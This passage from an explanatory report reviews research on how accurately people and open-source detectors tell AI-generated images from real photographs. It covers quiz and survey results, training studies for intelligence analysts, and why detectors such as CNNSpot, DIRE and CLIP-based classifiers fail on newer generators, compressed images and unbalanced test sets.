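The choice of pictures probably explains more of this spread than the date does. People scored 85% in Kim and Kim's test and 54% in Pavão's, though both used pictures of men and women made with 2025 generators. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the best result. At Northwestern, that kind of selection lowered accuracy by up to 31 points. Högemann and colleagues found that differences between images accounted for about 24% of the variation in whether an answer was right, and differences between people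 for less than 1%.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of real and AI-generated pictures. About two thirds of the pictures in Microsoft's quiz were AI-generated, so a player who answered "AI" every time would have scored just over 67%. The actual players scored 62%, which is better than a coin toss but worse than that strategy. In a test with equal numbers of real and AI-generated pictures, always answering "AI" would score 50%. The d′ column avoids this problem.

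The studies also differ in who took part. Visitors to the Northwestern site, players of Microsoft's quiz and the people who took the web tests by Pavão and by Kim and Kim all chose to participate, and people who enjoy spotting fakes may be better at it than average. Pavão, who recruited largely through personal and professional contacts, thinks the general public would do worse. A survey of US adults represents the public better, but people who answer survey questions quickly may try less hard than people who chose to play a game.

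The Northwestern study also limited viewing time for most pictures, while Kim and Kim's participants could look for as long as they liked. They typically took only about three seconds, so unlimited time probably explains little of their high score.

The best evidence that accuracy is declining therefore comes from comparisons within one project, where the people and the method stay roughly constant. Epoch's survey and Conjointly's repeated surveys both show accuracy falling as generators improve. The difference between Northwestern's 76% and Pavão's 52% is much weaker evidence, because Pavão set out to collect the hardest cases.

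### From a quiz to a feed

Participants in all these tests were told that some of the pictures were fake, a warning that nobody scrolling through a feed gets. Matthew Groh, who led the Northwestern research, told Kellogg Insight in *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025) that people scrolling through social media might miss a fake that they could spot by studying the picture. Pavão makes the same point about his own participants, who spent seven seconds on a picture that they might otherwise have scrolled past in a fraction of a second. The one-second condition at Northwestern comes closest to scrolling, but even there the visitors were looking for fakes, so their 72% is better read as an upper estimate of what people catch while scrolling.

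A quiz probably also exaggerates false alarms, because people who are not looking for fakes will doubt few real photographs. If they brought the quiz habit to a feed where most pictures are real, most of their suspicions could be wrong. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 pictures are AI-generated and a reader judges all of them with Northwestern's average accuracy. The reader catches 38 of the 50 but also suspects 247 of the 950 real photographs, so only about 13% of the suspicions are right.

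Readers can avoid some of this by calling a picture fake only when they find a definite flaw, but they will then miss more of the good fakes. Checking everything also has drawbacks. *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?* (Russell, 2026) describes research at the University of California, Davis, on the limits of leaving individuals to cope by being constantly sceptical.

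### Age and confidence

Older people did worse in the two studies that examined age most closely. Kim and Kim found that accuracy on phones fell by about 0.6 points per year of age, or 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65. On computers it fell by about 0.2 points a year, or 9 points over the same range. Small screens may make the task harder for older people, but participants chose their own device, and few older people chose a computer. Women in their sixties scored 16 points below men of the same age on phones, a gap that did not appear on computers.

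In Högemann and colleagues' survey, people aged 25 to 34 were right about 66% of the time and people aged 55 to 64 about 59%, but the older group had only ten people. Högemann and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Pocol and colleagues that found no significant difference by age among 260 people. It is therefore uncertain how much better younger people do, though they seem likely to do better.

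Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content*, a survey of 1,509 US adults in the summer of 2025, found that 57% were at least somewhat confident they could recognise AI-generated text, images or video. Confidence in judging images has risen while the task has become harder. In Conjointly's *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?*, 42% of respondents felt confident or extremely confident in September 2025, up from 31% in June 2023. The Nation (2026) reports that the Yale Youth Poll of spring 2026 found Americans aged 18 to 34 similarly confident. Younger people may be better than older people at spotting fakes and still overestimate their ability.

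Being good at remembering faces seems to help little in spotting AI-generated ones. TechSpot describes an Australian test of 125 people, including 36 "super recognizers", who are exceptionally good at remembering faces. Ordinary participants did slightly better than chance at telling AI-generated faces from real ones, the super recognizers did only a little better, and both groups were equally overconfident.

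Kim and Kim asked people how confident they were after they had judged all 20 portraits but before they saw their scores. The more confident people had generally done better, with a correlation of about 0.41 on phones. This doesn't show whether each person was more often right on the answers they felt surer about. Högemann and colleagues tested that by asking for a confidence rating with every picture.

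The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A figure of 0.5 would mean that confidence was no guide to accuracy. The result was 0.57 overall and 0.53 for real photographs. For images from FLUX.1-dev it was 0.42, meaning that people tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Participants who had used AI image tools scored slightly higher than the others, but their confidence matched their accuracy less well.

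## Training intelligence analysts to spot AI images

Untrained people misjudge about a quarter of well-chosen pictures. The question of whether training helps matters most for people who judge pictures at work, such as intelligence analysts, whose assessments go to senior officials. In 2024, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues gave a 30-minute lesson to 32 analysts employed by the US government. They published the results in June 2026 as *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*. Three of the researchers had also worked on the Northwestern experiment, and Gerstner works at the National Security Agency.

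### A lesson in the middle of a test

Each analyst judged 40 pictures before the lesson and 40 after it, spending an average of 27 seconds on each. The pictures came from a pool of 47 real photographs and 50 AI-generated images that the team drew from the Northwestern set. Most of these formed pairs of a real photograph and an AI-generated image of a similar scene. The team discarded answers about pictures that an analyst had seen before, which left 2,544 judgments.

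The team used a crossover design, splitting the pictures at random into two halves of 40, A and B, each with the same mix of portraits, full-length figures and groups. Group AB judged half A before the lesson and half B after it, and group BA did the reverse. Untrained and trained analysts therefore both judged every picture, so a better score after the lesson could not simply mean that the later pictures were easier. Nobody judged the same picture twice, so analysts could not rely on memory of an earlier judgment, although the lesson included five of the pictures they judged after it.

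An expert taught the lesson remotely with 32 slides, which covered the five groups of visible flaws described in the Northwestern work. The slides showed 50 AI-generated images and seven real photographs. The photographs had flaws with ordinary causes, such as compression or poor focus, to teach analysts that a flaw does not prove an image is AI-generated. The expert warned them against relying on any single clue.

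After the lesson, the share of the analysts' written comments that mentioned bodies fell from 58% to 44%, while the share that mentioned objects that could not work rose from 30% to 39%. Northwestern's visitors tended to overlook this second clue. One analyst wrote that "chair seats don't levitate, usually". Comments were optional, and there were fewer after the lesson, so these shifts are only suggestive.

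### What the nine points measure

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues report that the lesson raised overall accuracy by 9 percentage points from 72%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) of 2.7 to 15.4 points. They report gains of 14.2 points for real photographs (interval 0.7 to 27.7) and 4 points for AI-generated images (interval −5.8 to 13.8).

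The interval for real photographs is very wide. The analysts would get between one more photograph right in about 140 and more than one more in four. The 2,544 judgments do not narrow it much because they came from only 32 people, and each person's answers reflect the same habits.

More importantly, these figures do not measure the effect of the lesson. The paper's published estimates imply the following average accuracy for each half of the pictures.

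| | Half A | Half B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 72% (group AB) | 68% (group BA) |
| After the lesson | 78% (group BA) | 73% (group AB) |

Trained analysts did 6 points better than untrained ones on half A and 5 points better on half B, so the lesson's effect is about 5.5 points. The paper's figure of 9 points is the difference between two groups' improvements. Group BA, which took half B before the lesson and half A after it, improved by 10 points (68% to 78%). Group AB, which took the halves in the opposite order, improved by 1 point (72% to 73%). Because both groups took the lesson, the subtraction cancels its effect and leaves twice the difference in difficulty between the halves. Half B was about 4.5 points harder.

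The mistake is easy to see in the paper's result for portraits. Analysts started at 69.3%, and the reported gain of 39.8 points would take them to 109%.

The same correction gives a gain of about 8 points on AI-generated images and 3 points on real photographs. The average of two groups' improvements has half the uncertainty of the difference between them, so the published intervals also give approximate intervals for the corrected figures: 2 to 9 points overall, 3 to 13 on AI-generated images and −4 to 10 on real photographs. The lesson probably helped, mainly by teaching analysts to catch more fakes, but it is unclear from the data whether it made them better at recognising real photographs.

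The paper's signal detection analysis, which averages the two groups correctly, supports this reading. Sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36, a change that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.003). Response bias (c) moved by 0.12 towards answering "AI", a shift small enough to be due to chance. If false alarms had really fallen by 14 points while hits rose by only 4, c would have moved towards "real".

Thirty-two people are also too few to show who benefits most. Analysts with no digital forensics experience gained 9.2 points and those with more than a year gained 2.0, but each group had only about ten people and the intervals overlap. Before the lesson, the analysts overall did about as well as the public had on the larger set of pictures.

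### Seeing better or trusting less

Training that makes people suspicious of every image will also help them catch more fakes. Earlier studies, mostly of faces, show how often people become more suspicious and catch more fakes at the same time.

Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, tested 237 US adults on three rounds of 32 faces, with a lesson between rounds. Half the faces were real and half came from two AI face generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3. One group studied flaws such as mismatched earrings and blotchy skin, another pressed a button to see real faces alongside a fake with similar features, and a third did both. Across all groups, the share of fakes caught rose from 52.0% to 71.3% after the first lesson and was 70.0% after the second. Accuracy on real faces fell from 64% to 59.2% and then to 56.8%.

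These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.41 before any lesson, 0.80 after one and 0.70 after two. People got better at telling real faces from fake ones after the first lesson, but the second seems only to have made them more likely to call a face fake. The effect was clearest among people who had scored above the median in the first round and studied only flaws. Their accuracy on real faces fell from 75.8% to 53.7%. Some fall is normal among people selected for a good first score, but comparable people whose lessons also showed real faces, including their harmless oddities, ended at about 70% to 72%.

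Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, compared super-recognizers with ordinary people. Separate groups of 61 to 76 people judged whether faces were real or made by StyleGAN3, with or without a five-minute lesson that pointed out flaws and gave feedback on ten practice faces. Ordinary people caught 31% of the fakes without the lesson and 51% with it. Their d′, which measures how well they told fake faces from real ones, rose only from −0.49 to −0.07. A negative d′ means they called real faces fake more often than they called fake faces fake, and zero is chance, so the lesson only brought them to about chance. Super-recognizers scored 0.02 without the lesson and 0.74 with it, which made them useful but still far from reliable.

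In a second experiment, Gray and colleagues removed response bias by showing new participants a real face and a fake side by side and asking them to pick the fake, so a general readiness to say "fake" could not help. Super-recognizers were 54% accurate without the lesson and 64% accurate with it, while ordinary people were 42% accurate without it and 48% accurate with it. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from being better at telling fake faces from real ones.

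The evidence for written advice alone is weaker. Gray and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg compared an untrained group with three others: one saw labelled fakes, one read a list of likely flaws, and one read the list and got reminders. The untrained group was right 51% of the time and the others around 60%, but the differences were not statistically significant.

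*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five kinds of lesson among 1,112 US adults, using images of varied subjects. One group read short descriptions of flaws in AI images, and another read the same text with an example image for each flaw. A third played a game of finding the flaws, a fourth judged ten images with feedback, and a fifth read about how image generators work. Only the first two clearly helped people catch fakes. An untrained group caught 61.3% of the fakes, those who read the text caught 68.8%, and those who also saw the example images caught 74.3%.

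The illustrated lesson also lowered accuracy on real photographs, from 84.0% to 80.0%. The researchers concluded that none of the lessons increased scepticism towards real images, but their test was inconclusive: the interval ran from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 9. Adding pictures to the text barely improved d′ (about 1.49 with pictures and 1.44 without) and mostly made people readier to answer "AI". If the illustrated lesson had changed only that readiness, people would still have caught about 71% of the fakes, so the change in readiness accounts for most of the 13-point gain in fakes caught.

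The table compares these lessons. A positive c means that people leaned towards answering "real". Gray and colleagues reported their own figures, and the others are calculated from average accuracy.

| Lesson | d′ without and with the lesson | c without and with the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, analysts | 1.1 → 1.5 | −0.2 → −0.3 |
| Chen and colleagues, first lesson | 0.41 → 0.80 | 0.15 → −0.17 |
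| Gray and colleagues, super-recognizers | 0.02 → 0.74 | 0.32 → −0.02 |
| Gray and colleagues, ordinary people | −0.49 → −0.07 | 0.34 → 0.00 |
| Geissler and colleagues, text only | 1.28 → 1.44 | 0.35 → 0.23 |
| Geissler and colleagues, text and pictures | 1.28 → 1.49 | 0.35 → 0.09 |

Every lesson improved d′ and also shifted people towards answering "AI". This shift is not always harmful, because most of these people initially leaned towards "real", and Gray's participants ended with no leaning. The analysts already leaned slightly towards "AI", so a further shift is less welcome for them.

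Whether the illustrated lesson is worth the extra false alarms depends on the share of pictures that are AI-generated. Suppose someone looks at 1,000 pictures, 50 of them AI-generated. At the accuracy Geissler and colleagues measured, that person would catch 37 fakes with the lesson and 31 without it, but would wrongly suspect 190 real photographs instead of 152. If half the pictures were AI-generated, the lesson would help the person catch 65 more fakes, with 20 more false alarms. The lesson is therefore much more useful to an analyst sorting pictures that are already suspect than to someone scrolling through a feed.

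### Why the lessons wear out

Learning to spot a particular flaw can help only with pictures that contain it. If people learn to look for merged fingers and a new generator draws hands correctly, the skill won't help with its pictures, but any added suspicion of real photographs may remain. People who make fakes to deceive can make the lesson obsolete sooner by discarding pictures with obvious flaws.

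Gray and colleagues describe a close precedent in research on morphed passport photographs, which blend two people's faces so that both can use one document. Training worked when the morphs had blurred hair and jawlines. When the researchers removed those flaws in another study and taught people to look for subtler signs such as smooth skin, the training had no effect. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) found that a lesson helped people catch fake faces but also led them to reject more real ones. They expect that trainers will have to rewrite their guidelines as generators change.

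The analysts' lesson and test both used generators from 2024 or earlier, and several of the flaws taught in the lesson have since become rarer. The lesson's effect on images from 2026 is unknown but probably smaller. Skills can partly carry over between generators, however. Chen's lessons used only StyleGAN3 faces. Before the lessons, people called about 36% of both the StyleGAN2 faces and the real ones fake, so they could not tell the two apart. After one lesson, they called about 59% of the StyleGAN2 faces and 41% of the real ones fake.

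In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (June 2026), Dawel, George and colleagues taught people to attend to the whole face. Generators learn what faces have in common, so the faces they produce tend to be unusually symmetrical, well proportioned and attractive. Untrained people often take these qualities as signs of a real person. The researchers directed attention to six such qualities, including symmetry and memorability, without telling people how to use them. All 45 participants improved, and average accuracy nearly doubled, so it must have started at about half or lower. A control group that took the test twice without training ruled out practice as the explanation, and a Canadian team replicated the result online.

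This approach may last longer, but the evidence so far covers only StyleGAN faces. The Australian National University's account of the study, *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), says the team does not yet know whether the training works on other generators. The approach also fits poorly with older advice. Rehman's lesson taught people that an asymmetrical face might be AI-generated, whereas Dawel's team says AI-generated faces tend to be more symmetrical than real ones.

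Few studies have checked whether people remember what they learned. Geissler and colleagues retested 764 of their participants after two weeks with new pictures. People who had taken the illustrated lesson caught 68.4% of the fakes, and the untrained group caught 63.5%. The trained group's lead had shrunk from 13 points to about 5 and was no longer statistically significant. The untrained group did no better than it had in the first test, which suggests that practice alone explains little of the improvement in such experiments.

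*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments with 661 people and a longer-lasting benefit from training. The lesson combined advice on features that distinguish real faces from fake ones with repeated practice, and participants could still tell StyleGAN2 faces from real ones better than chance after 20 days. Untrained people did worse than chance. Practice may have made the training last, but the test was also narrower because all the fakes came from one generator. Neither the analysts nor Gray's participants took a later test.

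## Sixteen open detectors: how they work and where they fail

Like trained people, trained detectors learn from examples of particular generators, and the next generator may not make the same mistakes. Unlike people, software can learn from millions of examples and measure differences too small to see. Researchers have published dozens of detectors that anyone can download and run. Some look for traces that a generator leaves when it enlarges a picture, some rebuild the picture with a generator and measure how much it changes, and some put a simple classifier on top of a general-purpose vision model.

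### Traces of enlargement

An image generator usually starts from a small grid of numbers and enlarges it to full size, a process called upsampling. Each time the grid doubles in width and height, the network must compute three new values for every one it had. In the simplest scheme, it copies each value into a block of four. Later layers smooth the blocks, but neighbouring pixels can stay related in a pattern that repeats every few pixels. The decoder that expands a diffusion model's compressed picture also upsamples.

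*DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of exposing such patterns. A detector called NPR shrinks the image to half its size, enlarges it again by copying pixels and subtracts the result from the original, which leaves only the small differences between neighbouring pixels. FreqNet separates the image into waves of different widths, and a regular pattern makes the waves of certain widths stronger. In both cases a neural network learns from labelled examples which patterns come from generators.

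The best-known early detector of this kind, CNNSpot, comes from *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019). Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues trained a standard image-recognition network on pictures from a single GAN, ProGAN, and found that it also recognised pictures from other GANs. They concluded that the generators of the time left "detectable fingerprints", but warned that better generators might leave none, and that someone trying to deceive people could keep making images until one got past the detector.

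The method soon became less effective as diffusion models appeared. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, retrained CNNSpot on images from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early diffusion model. It detected 95.3% of ProGAN images, but only 16.3% of FLUX.1-dev images and 5.8% of Midjourney 6 images.

### Rebuilding the image

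DIRE, which another team published in 2023, uses a diffusion model to test the picture. It adds noise to the image x in many small steps, then has the diffusion model remove the noise again, which produces a rebuilt image R(x). It then measures the difference at every pixel:

Δ(x) = |x − R(x)|.

A classifier learns from labelled examples which maps of differences belong to AI-generated images.

Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images*, explain why comparing an image x with a diffusion model's reconstruction of it should help detect generated images. A diffusion model can produce only a certain range of images. If x came from such a model, it already lies in that range, and rebuilding changes it only by a random disturbance δ, so the difference is |δ|. A photograph usually lies outside the range, so the model pulls it towards the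 nearest image it can make, Π(x), and the difference is |x − Π(x) − δ|.

The method weakens as generators improve. Suppose a photograph's pixels differ from the nearest image the model can make by 20 levels of brightness, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and the random disturbance is at most 5. The photograph then changes by 15 to 25 levels and the AI-generated image by at most 5, so the two are easy to separate. If a better model can come within one level of the photograph, the photograph changes by at most 6, and the two overlap almost completely.

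Qi and colleagues try to cancel the disturbance by rebuilding twice. With x′ = R(x) and x″ = R(x′), they calculate

Δ²(x) = |x − x′| − |x′ − x″|.

Since x′ came from the model, the second term contains only the disturbance. Subtracting it leaves the gap between the photograph and the model's range, provided that the disturbance is similar in both rounds. Qi and colleagues report improvements of around 20% to 30% over the strongest competing detector. Their system has one classifier for Δ and another for Δ², and labels an image real only if both classifiers do. This rule catches more AI-generated images, but it also mislabels a photograph whenever either classifier gives a false alarm.

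Rebuilding is also slow, because it takes many steps per image. A later detector, LaRE², adds and removes noise only once, in the compressed version of the picture. Another, AEROBLADE, needs no training. It compresses the image with a generator's compressor, expands it and measures the change.

### A classifier on a frozen vision model

In 2023 Utkarsh Ojha and colleagues built a detector on CLIP, a model that had been trained to match pictures with their captions but never to find fakes. CLIP turns a picture into a long list of numbers that describes it. Ojha's team left CLIP unchanged and compared each picture's numbers with those of known real and AI-generated images, either by finding the nearest known image or by training a simple classifier. They hoped that a model that had not been trained on one generator's traces would rely less on those traces.

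Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SSAFE*, use the same design with a newer vision model, PE-Core. If f is the list of numbers for image x, the score is

h(x) = σ(w · f + b).

The classifier multiplies each number in f by its weight in the list w, adds the results and adds a constant b. The function σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts only w and b, so a few thousand images can be enough.

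Lee and colleagues found that vision models trained on pictures with text already place real and AI-generated images in separate groups, while DINO models, trained on pictures alone, mix them much more. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) still built a good detector with DINO in *MIRROR*, using it to learn 4,096 typical patterns from 200,000 real photographs. The detector rebuilds each patch of a new image from 128 of these patterns and treats whatever it can't rebuild as evidence of AI. Because the patterns come from photographs, photographs leave a smaller remainder than AI-generated images do, the reverse of DIRE. When Liu and colleagues mixed AI-generated images into the patterns, average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 84.5%, about the same as with no patterns.

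### Sixteen methods without retraining

A newsroom that downloads a detector will probably run it without changes. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested detectors this way in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*. They ran 16 published methods, in 23 versions, on samples from 12 image sets that together contain 2.6 million images from 291 generators, with no retraining and a threshold of 0.5 throughout. Ren and several co-authors are affiliated with ScamAI, which sells detection, so they have a commercial interest in finding that free tools fail, but independent groups have found similar failings.

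Average accuracy ranged from 37.5% for CNNSpot to 75.0% for Community Forensics, whose developers collected training images from 4,803 generators. The 75.0% figure is uncertain because the paper's ranking table gives 78.0%, and the separate scores in its appendix average at least 81% for each of three released versions of the detector.

No detector was best on every image set. SAFE, for example, classified 99.8% of the images correctly in one set and 3.2% in another. Ren and colleagues compared the detectors' rankings across image sets using rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.87, with a median of 0.52, so a detector's rank in one published comparison may be a poor guide to its rank in another.

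Much of this variation comes from training data. Ren and colleagues tested three versions of the AIDE detector that differ only in their training images. All three were right on more than 98% of the GenImage set. On MNW, which includes images from newer generators, the version trained on GenImage was right 53.5% of the time and the version trained on ProGAN was right 4.7% of the time.

As a group, the detectors did worse on newer generators. Average accuracy was about 79% on images from generators released in 2020 and 2021, and about 38% on those from 2024. It was 18% for Adobe's Firefly 4, 19% for Google's Imagen 4 and 21% for Flux Dev. A few detectors were nearly perfect on many recent generators while others failed almost completely, so an average describes neither group well.

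### How accuracy falls below 50%

Coin-tossing would be right half the time, so an accuracy of 37.5% looks worse than useless. Usually it means that the test contained many more AI-generated images than real ones. If s is the share of AI-generated images in the test,

accuracy = s × TPR + (1 − s) × (1 − FPR).

In the test by Li and colleagues, CNNSpot correctly identified 98.2% of real images and 11.6% of AI-generated ones. These same rates give an accuracy of 54.9% on a test with equal numbers of each, about 20% if 90% of the images are AI-generated, and 11.6% if all of them are.

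Ren and colleagues describe their samples as balanced, but several scores are hard to reconcile with that. Ojha's detector was right on 0.2% of one set. On a balanced set, it would have had to misjudge nearly every real image and nearly every AI-generated one, so reversing its answers would make it almost perfect. It is much more likely that the set was almost entirely AI-generated and that the detector called nearly everything real. The average of 37.5% therefore reflects a strong tendency to answer "real" on sets full of AI-generated images, and it is weak evidence about false alarms.

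The threshold can also be in the wrong place. Researchers check for this with the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen AI-generated image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Ren and colleagues found cases with an AUC above 0.8 but an accuracy below 50%, because the detector ranked the images well but the threshold of 0.5 was in the wrong part of the range. Similarly, in *REALIS*, a detector called DMID had an AUC of about 0.92 on images from one version of FLUX but caught only 35% of them at a threshold of 0.5.

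Some detectors tend to score real images as more likely to be fake than AI-generated images. AIDE was almost perfect on GenImage in Ren's test, but its AUC on the same set in REALIS was 0.08. This means it gave the real image the higher fake score in about 92% of real-fake pairs, which is too consistent to be guessing. The cause may be a difference in file format or set-up between the two tests. A user could easily get reversed answers from a working tool in the same way.

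### Real images passed, AI-generated images caught

Li and colleagues built their benchmark, AIGIBench, with equal numbers of real and AI-generated images and reported accuracy on each separately, which avoids the problem of unequal mixes. They retrained 11 detectors on 144,000 images and tested them on 25 sets of images. The table shows five of these detectors. Its last column applies the base-rate formula to a feed in which 5% of images are AI-generated.

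| Detector | Real images passed | AI-generated images caught | Caught after JPEG compression | Share of flags that are right at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 98.2% | 11.6% | 17.2% | 25% |
| NPR | 93.8% | 41.9% | 0.2% | 26% |
| Ojha's detector | 73.3% | 71.5% | 33.0% | 12% |
| AIDE | 88.1% | 67.0% | 1.5% | 23% |
| SAFE | 96.8% | 63.0% | 0.0% | 51% |

SAFE had the best overall accuracy, 79.9%. Ojha's detector caught the most AI-generated images but flagged more than a quarter of the real ones. In an ordinary feed, its flags would therefore be right far less often than CNNSpot's, even though CNNSpot misses nearly nine in ten AI-generated images.

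The detectors did very badly on face swaps, which count as AI-edited images because they keep most of the original photograph. SAFE caught 1.1% of the swaps made with one tool and 3.3% of those made with another, but 56.8% of those made with a third. A detector that relies on traces across the whole picture has little to detect when only the face has changed.

Compression hurt detection even more. JPEG files save space by discarding fine detail, which is where upsampling traces are found. When Li and colleagues compressed the test images to JPEG quality 50, a fairly strong setting, most detectors labeled nearly every image real. SAFE labeled every image real.

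Some detectors may have learned to recognise compression. If the real photographs in a training set are JPEG files and the AI-generated images are not, a detector can score well by telling the file types apart. Liu and colleagues removed this clue by compressing the AI-generated training images to match the photographs. After they retrained SAFE on these images, it averaged 49.7% on six standard test sets, no better than guessing. They also used a different training set from Li's, so file type may not explain the whole drop.

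Detector accuracy also depends on how the user prepares an image. Most detectors accept only a fixed size, so the software must shrink or crop larger images. SAFE wrongly flagged 3.2% of real images with cropping and 36.7% with shrinking, while the share of AI-generated images it caught hardly changed (63.0% and 66.5%). In the feed where 5% of images are AI-generated, shrinking instead of cropping would reduce the share of flags that are correct from 51% to about 9%.

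### Chameleon

The Chameleon image set was designed to be difficult. Its AI-generated images come from online art communities, whose members post realistic, high-resolution pictures that can fool people too. Liu and colleagues measured the balanced accuracy of 11 detectors on Chameleon. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real images and the share of AI-generated images judged correctly, so an unequal mix of the two can't explain a score below 50%. NPR scored 55.2%, SAFE 56.8%, and two detectors based on CLIP just under 58%. AIDE, which Chameleon's creators also designed, scored 65.7%, and Ojha's detector scored 39.5%. The REALIS team got similar results with downloaded versions of the detectors, eleven of which had AUCs between 0.31 and 0.69 on Chameleon.

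Newer detectors have beaten these results. DDA scored 83.5% and MIRROR 90.7%. MIRROR also averaged 94.0% on the six standard test sets and 91.2% on 16 collections of images from the internet. Five of those collections seem to contain only AI-generated images, because some rivals scored below 5% on them, but MIRROR's average without them is still 91.2%. Light processing barely lowered its average on the standard sets, to 93.8% after JPEG compression at quality 90 and 93.9% after a 10% reduction in size. Li and colleagues used much stronger compression, so the two robustness results are not comparable.

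Lee and colleagues' classifier also did fairly well on Chameleon, scoring 83.3%, but it made the opposite kind of error from older detectors. It caught 99.7% of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 33.1% of the real ones. In a feed with 5% AI-generated images, about 14% of its flags would be right. The version tested was trained on real photographs from older collections made for image-recognition research.

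### What the training photographs do

To measure the effect of training data, Lee and colleagues trained four versions of a classifier on the same frozen vision model, changing only the training images. They tested each version on RealWorldBench, a new collection of recent smartphone and web photographs and images from 28 generators. The table adds how each version would classify a feed of 1,000,000 images, 50,000 of them AI-generated.

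| Training set | Training images | Real photographs passed | AI-generated images caught | Real photographs wrongly flagged in the feed | AI-generated images missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFake | 50,000 | 29.7% | 94.9% | 667,850 | 2,550 | 6.6% |
| AIGIBench | 288,000 | 65.6% | 78.4% | 326,800 | 10,800 | 10.7% |
| Universal | 50,000 | 96.8% | 95.3% | 30,400 | 2,350 | 61% |
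| Curated | 10,000 | 98.3% | 94.4% | 16,150 | 2,800 | 75% |

Three of the four versions catch about 95% of AI-generated images, so testing them only on fakes would show almost no difference between them. But the OpenFake version would flag 72% of the whole feed, and a flag from it would raise the chance that a picture is AI-generated only from 5% to 6.6%. A flag from the universal version would raise that chance to 61%.

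The OpenFake version did well on familiar images. On OpenFake's own test images, a version trained on 10,000 OpenFake images passed 99.4% of the real photographs and caught 98.3% of the fakes. If 5% of the images were fake, about 90% of its flags would be right. A user could not have told from those scores that it might flag most real photographs from another source as fake.

Lee and colleagues attribute such failures to outdated photographs in the training data. Many training sets take their real images from old, low-resolution collections, while AI-generated images tend to be large and sharp. A detector can then learn to treat sharpness as a sign of AI and mislabel sharp photographs from new phones. Lee and colleagues built the universal set by adding 5,000 recent high-quality photographs to an existing set of 45,000 images. They added no new fakes because the existing set already covered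 enough generators.

They then reduced the universal set to 10,000 images by measuring how similar the generators' images look to the vision model, grouping similar generators and keeping a few representatives of each group. The smaller set produced about half as many false positives as the universal one but missed 450 more fakes per million images. Its AUC was slightly lower, 0.990 against 0.995, so the choice between them depends mostly on where the 0.5 threshold falls. Selecting generators this way improved overall accuracy only modestly, to 96.4% from 94.9% for generators picked at random.

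A better threshold would also have recovered some of the OpenFake version's lost performance, since its AUC on RealWorldBench was 0.875. But finding that threshold requires a sample of labelled images like those the detector will be used on, and anyone with such a sample could also retrain the classifier.

The best figures in the table probably overstate performance somewhat, because the added training photographs came partly from Pexels and Pixabay, two free photo sites that also supplied some of RealWorldBench's real photographs. On AIGIBench's test images, the curated version still passed 98.6% of the real images but caught only 80.1% of the AI-generated ones. At those rates, about 75% of flags in the 5% feed would be correct, and the detector would miss nearly 10,000 fakes.

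Even so, these results qualify the low averages for new generators in Ren's test. The curated version was trained on images from eight mostly old generators, yet it caught 99.0% of images from Flux Dev and 97.1% of those from Imagen 4. Ren's detectors averaged 21% and 19% on those two generators. The two tests used different images, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it. Recent images evidently still contain something a detector can use. The curated version did worse on Ideogram, catching 72.4% of images, and on Seedream 3, catching 77.9%.

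### REALIS and the vision-language models

REALIS, published in September 2026, combines new generators with heavy processing. It contains 1.43 million images, including AI-generated ones from 42 generators. The team wrote a prompt from each real picture and gave it to three or four generators, so that a picture's subject wouldn't reveal whether it was real. For a harder subset, REALIS-Expert, the team chose images whose content and quality are about equally common among real and AI-generated pictures. It then applied one to five alterations in sequence to copies of these images, drawing on 35 kinds that include blur, noise, repeated compression and colour changes.

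The team tested 35 detectors. On the processed Expert images, the best conventional detector had an AUC of 0.550 as downloaded, and the best one retrained on REALIS had 0.752. These correspond to d′ values of about 0.18 and 0.96, assuming the scores follow bell curves of equal width (d′ = √2 × z(AUC)). Untrained visitors to the Northwestern site had a d′ of 1.35, though on different, unprocessed pictures. A good score on an older test can mean little. The detector RINE had an AUC of 0.973 on GenImage but 0.443 on the processed Expert images.

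Retrained detectors did very well on clean images. DMID reached an AUC of 0.985 on the ordinary test set (a d′ of about 3.1), but its AUC fell to about 0.63 on the processed Expert images. Ojha's detector, which had been weaker on clean images, did best on the Expert images with 0.752, up from 0.422 before retraining. It also caught more AI-generated images than any other detector after Li and colleagues compressed their test images, although compression cut its catch rate by more than half. A detector that uses a frozen vision model, as Ojha's does, may therefore be more useful on processed images than one that searches for fine traces, provided that its classifier learns from suitable examples.

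Detector performance depended much more on the generator than on the subject of the picture. Average AUC varied by about 0.31 between generators and by only 0.05 between types of content. Most detectors did poorly on Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo, while images from the more prominent Imagen 4 Ultra were relatively easy to detect. A generator's fame or release date is therefore a poor guide to how detectable its images are.

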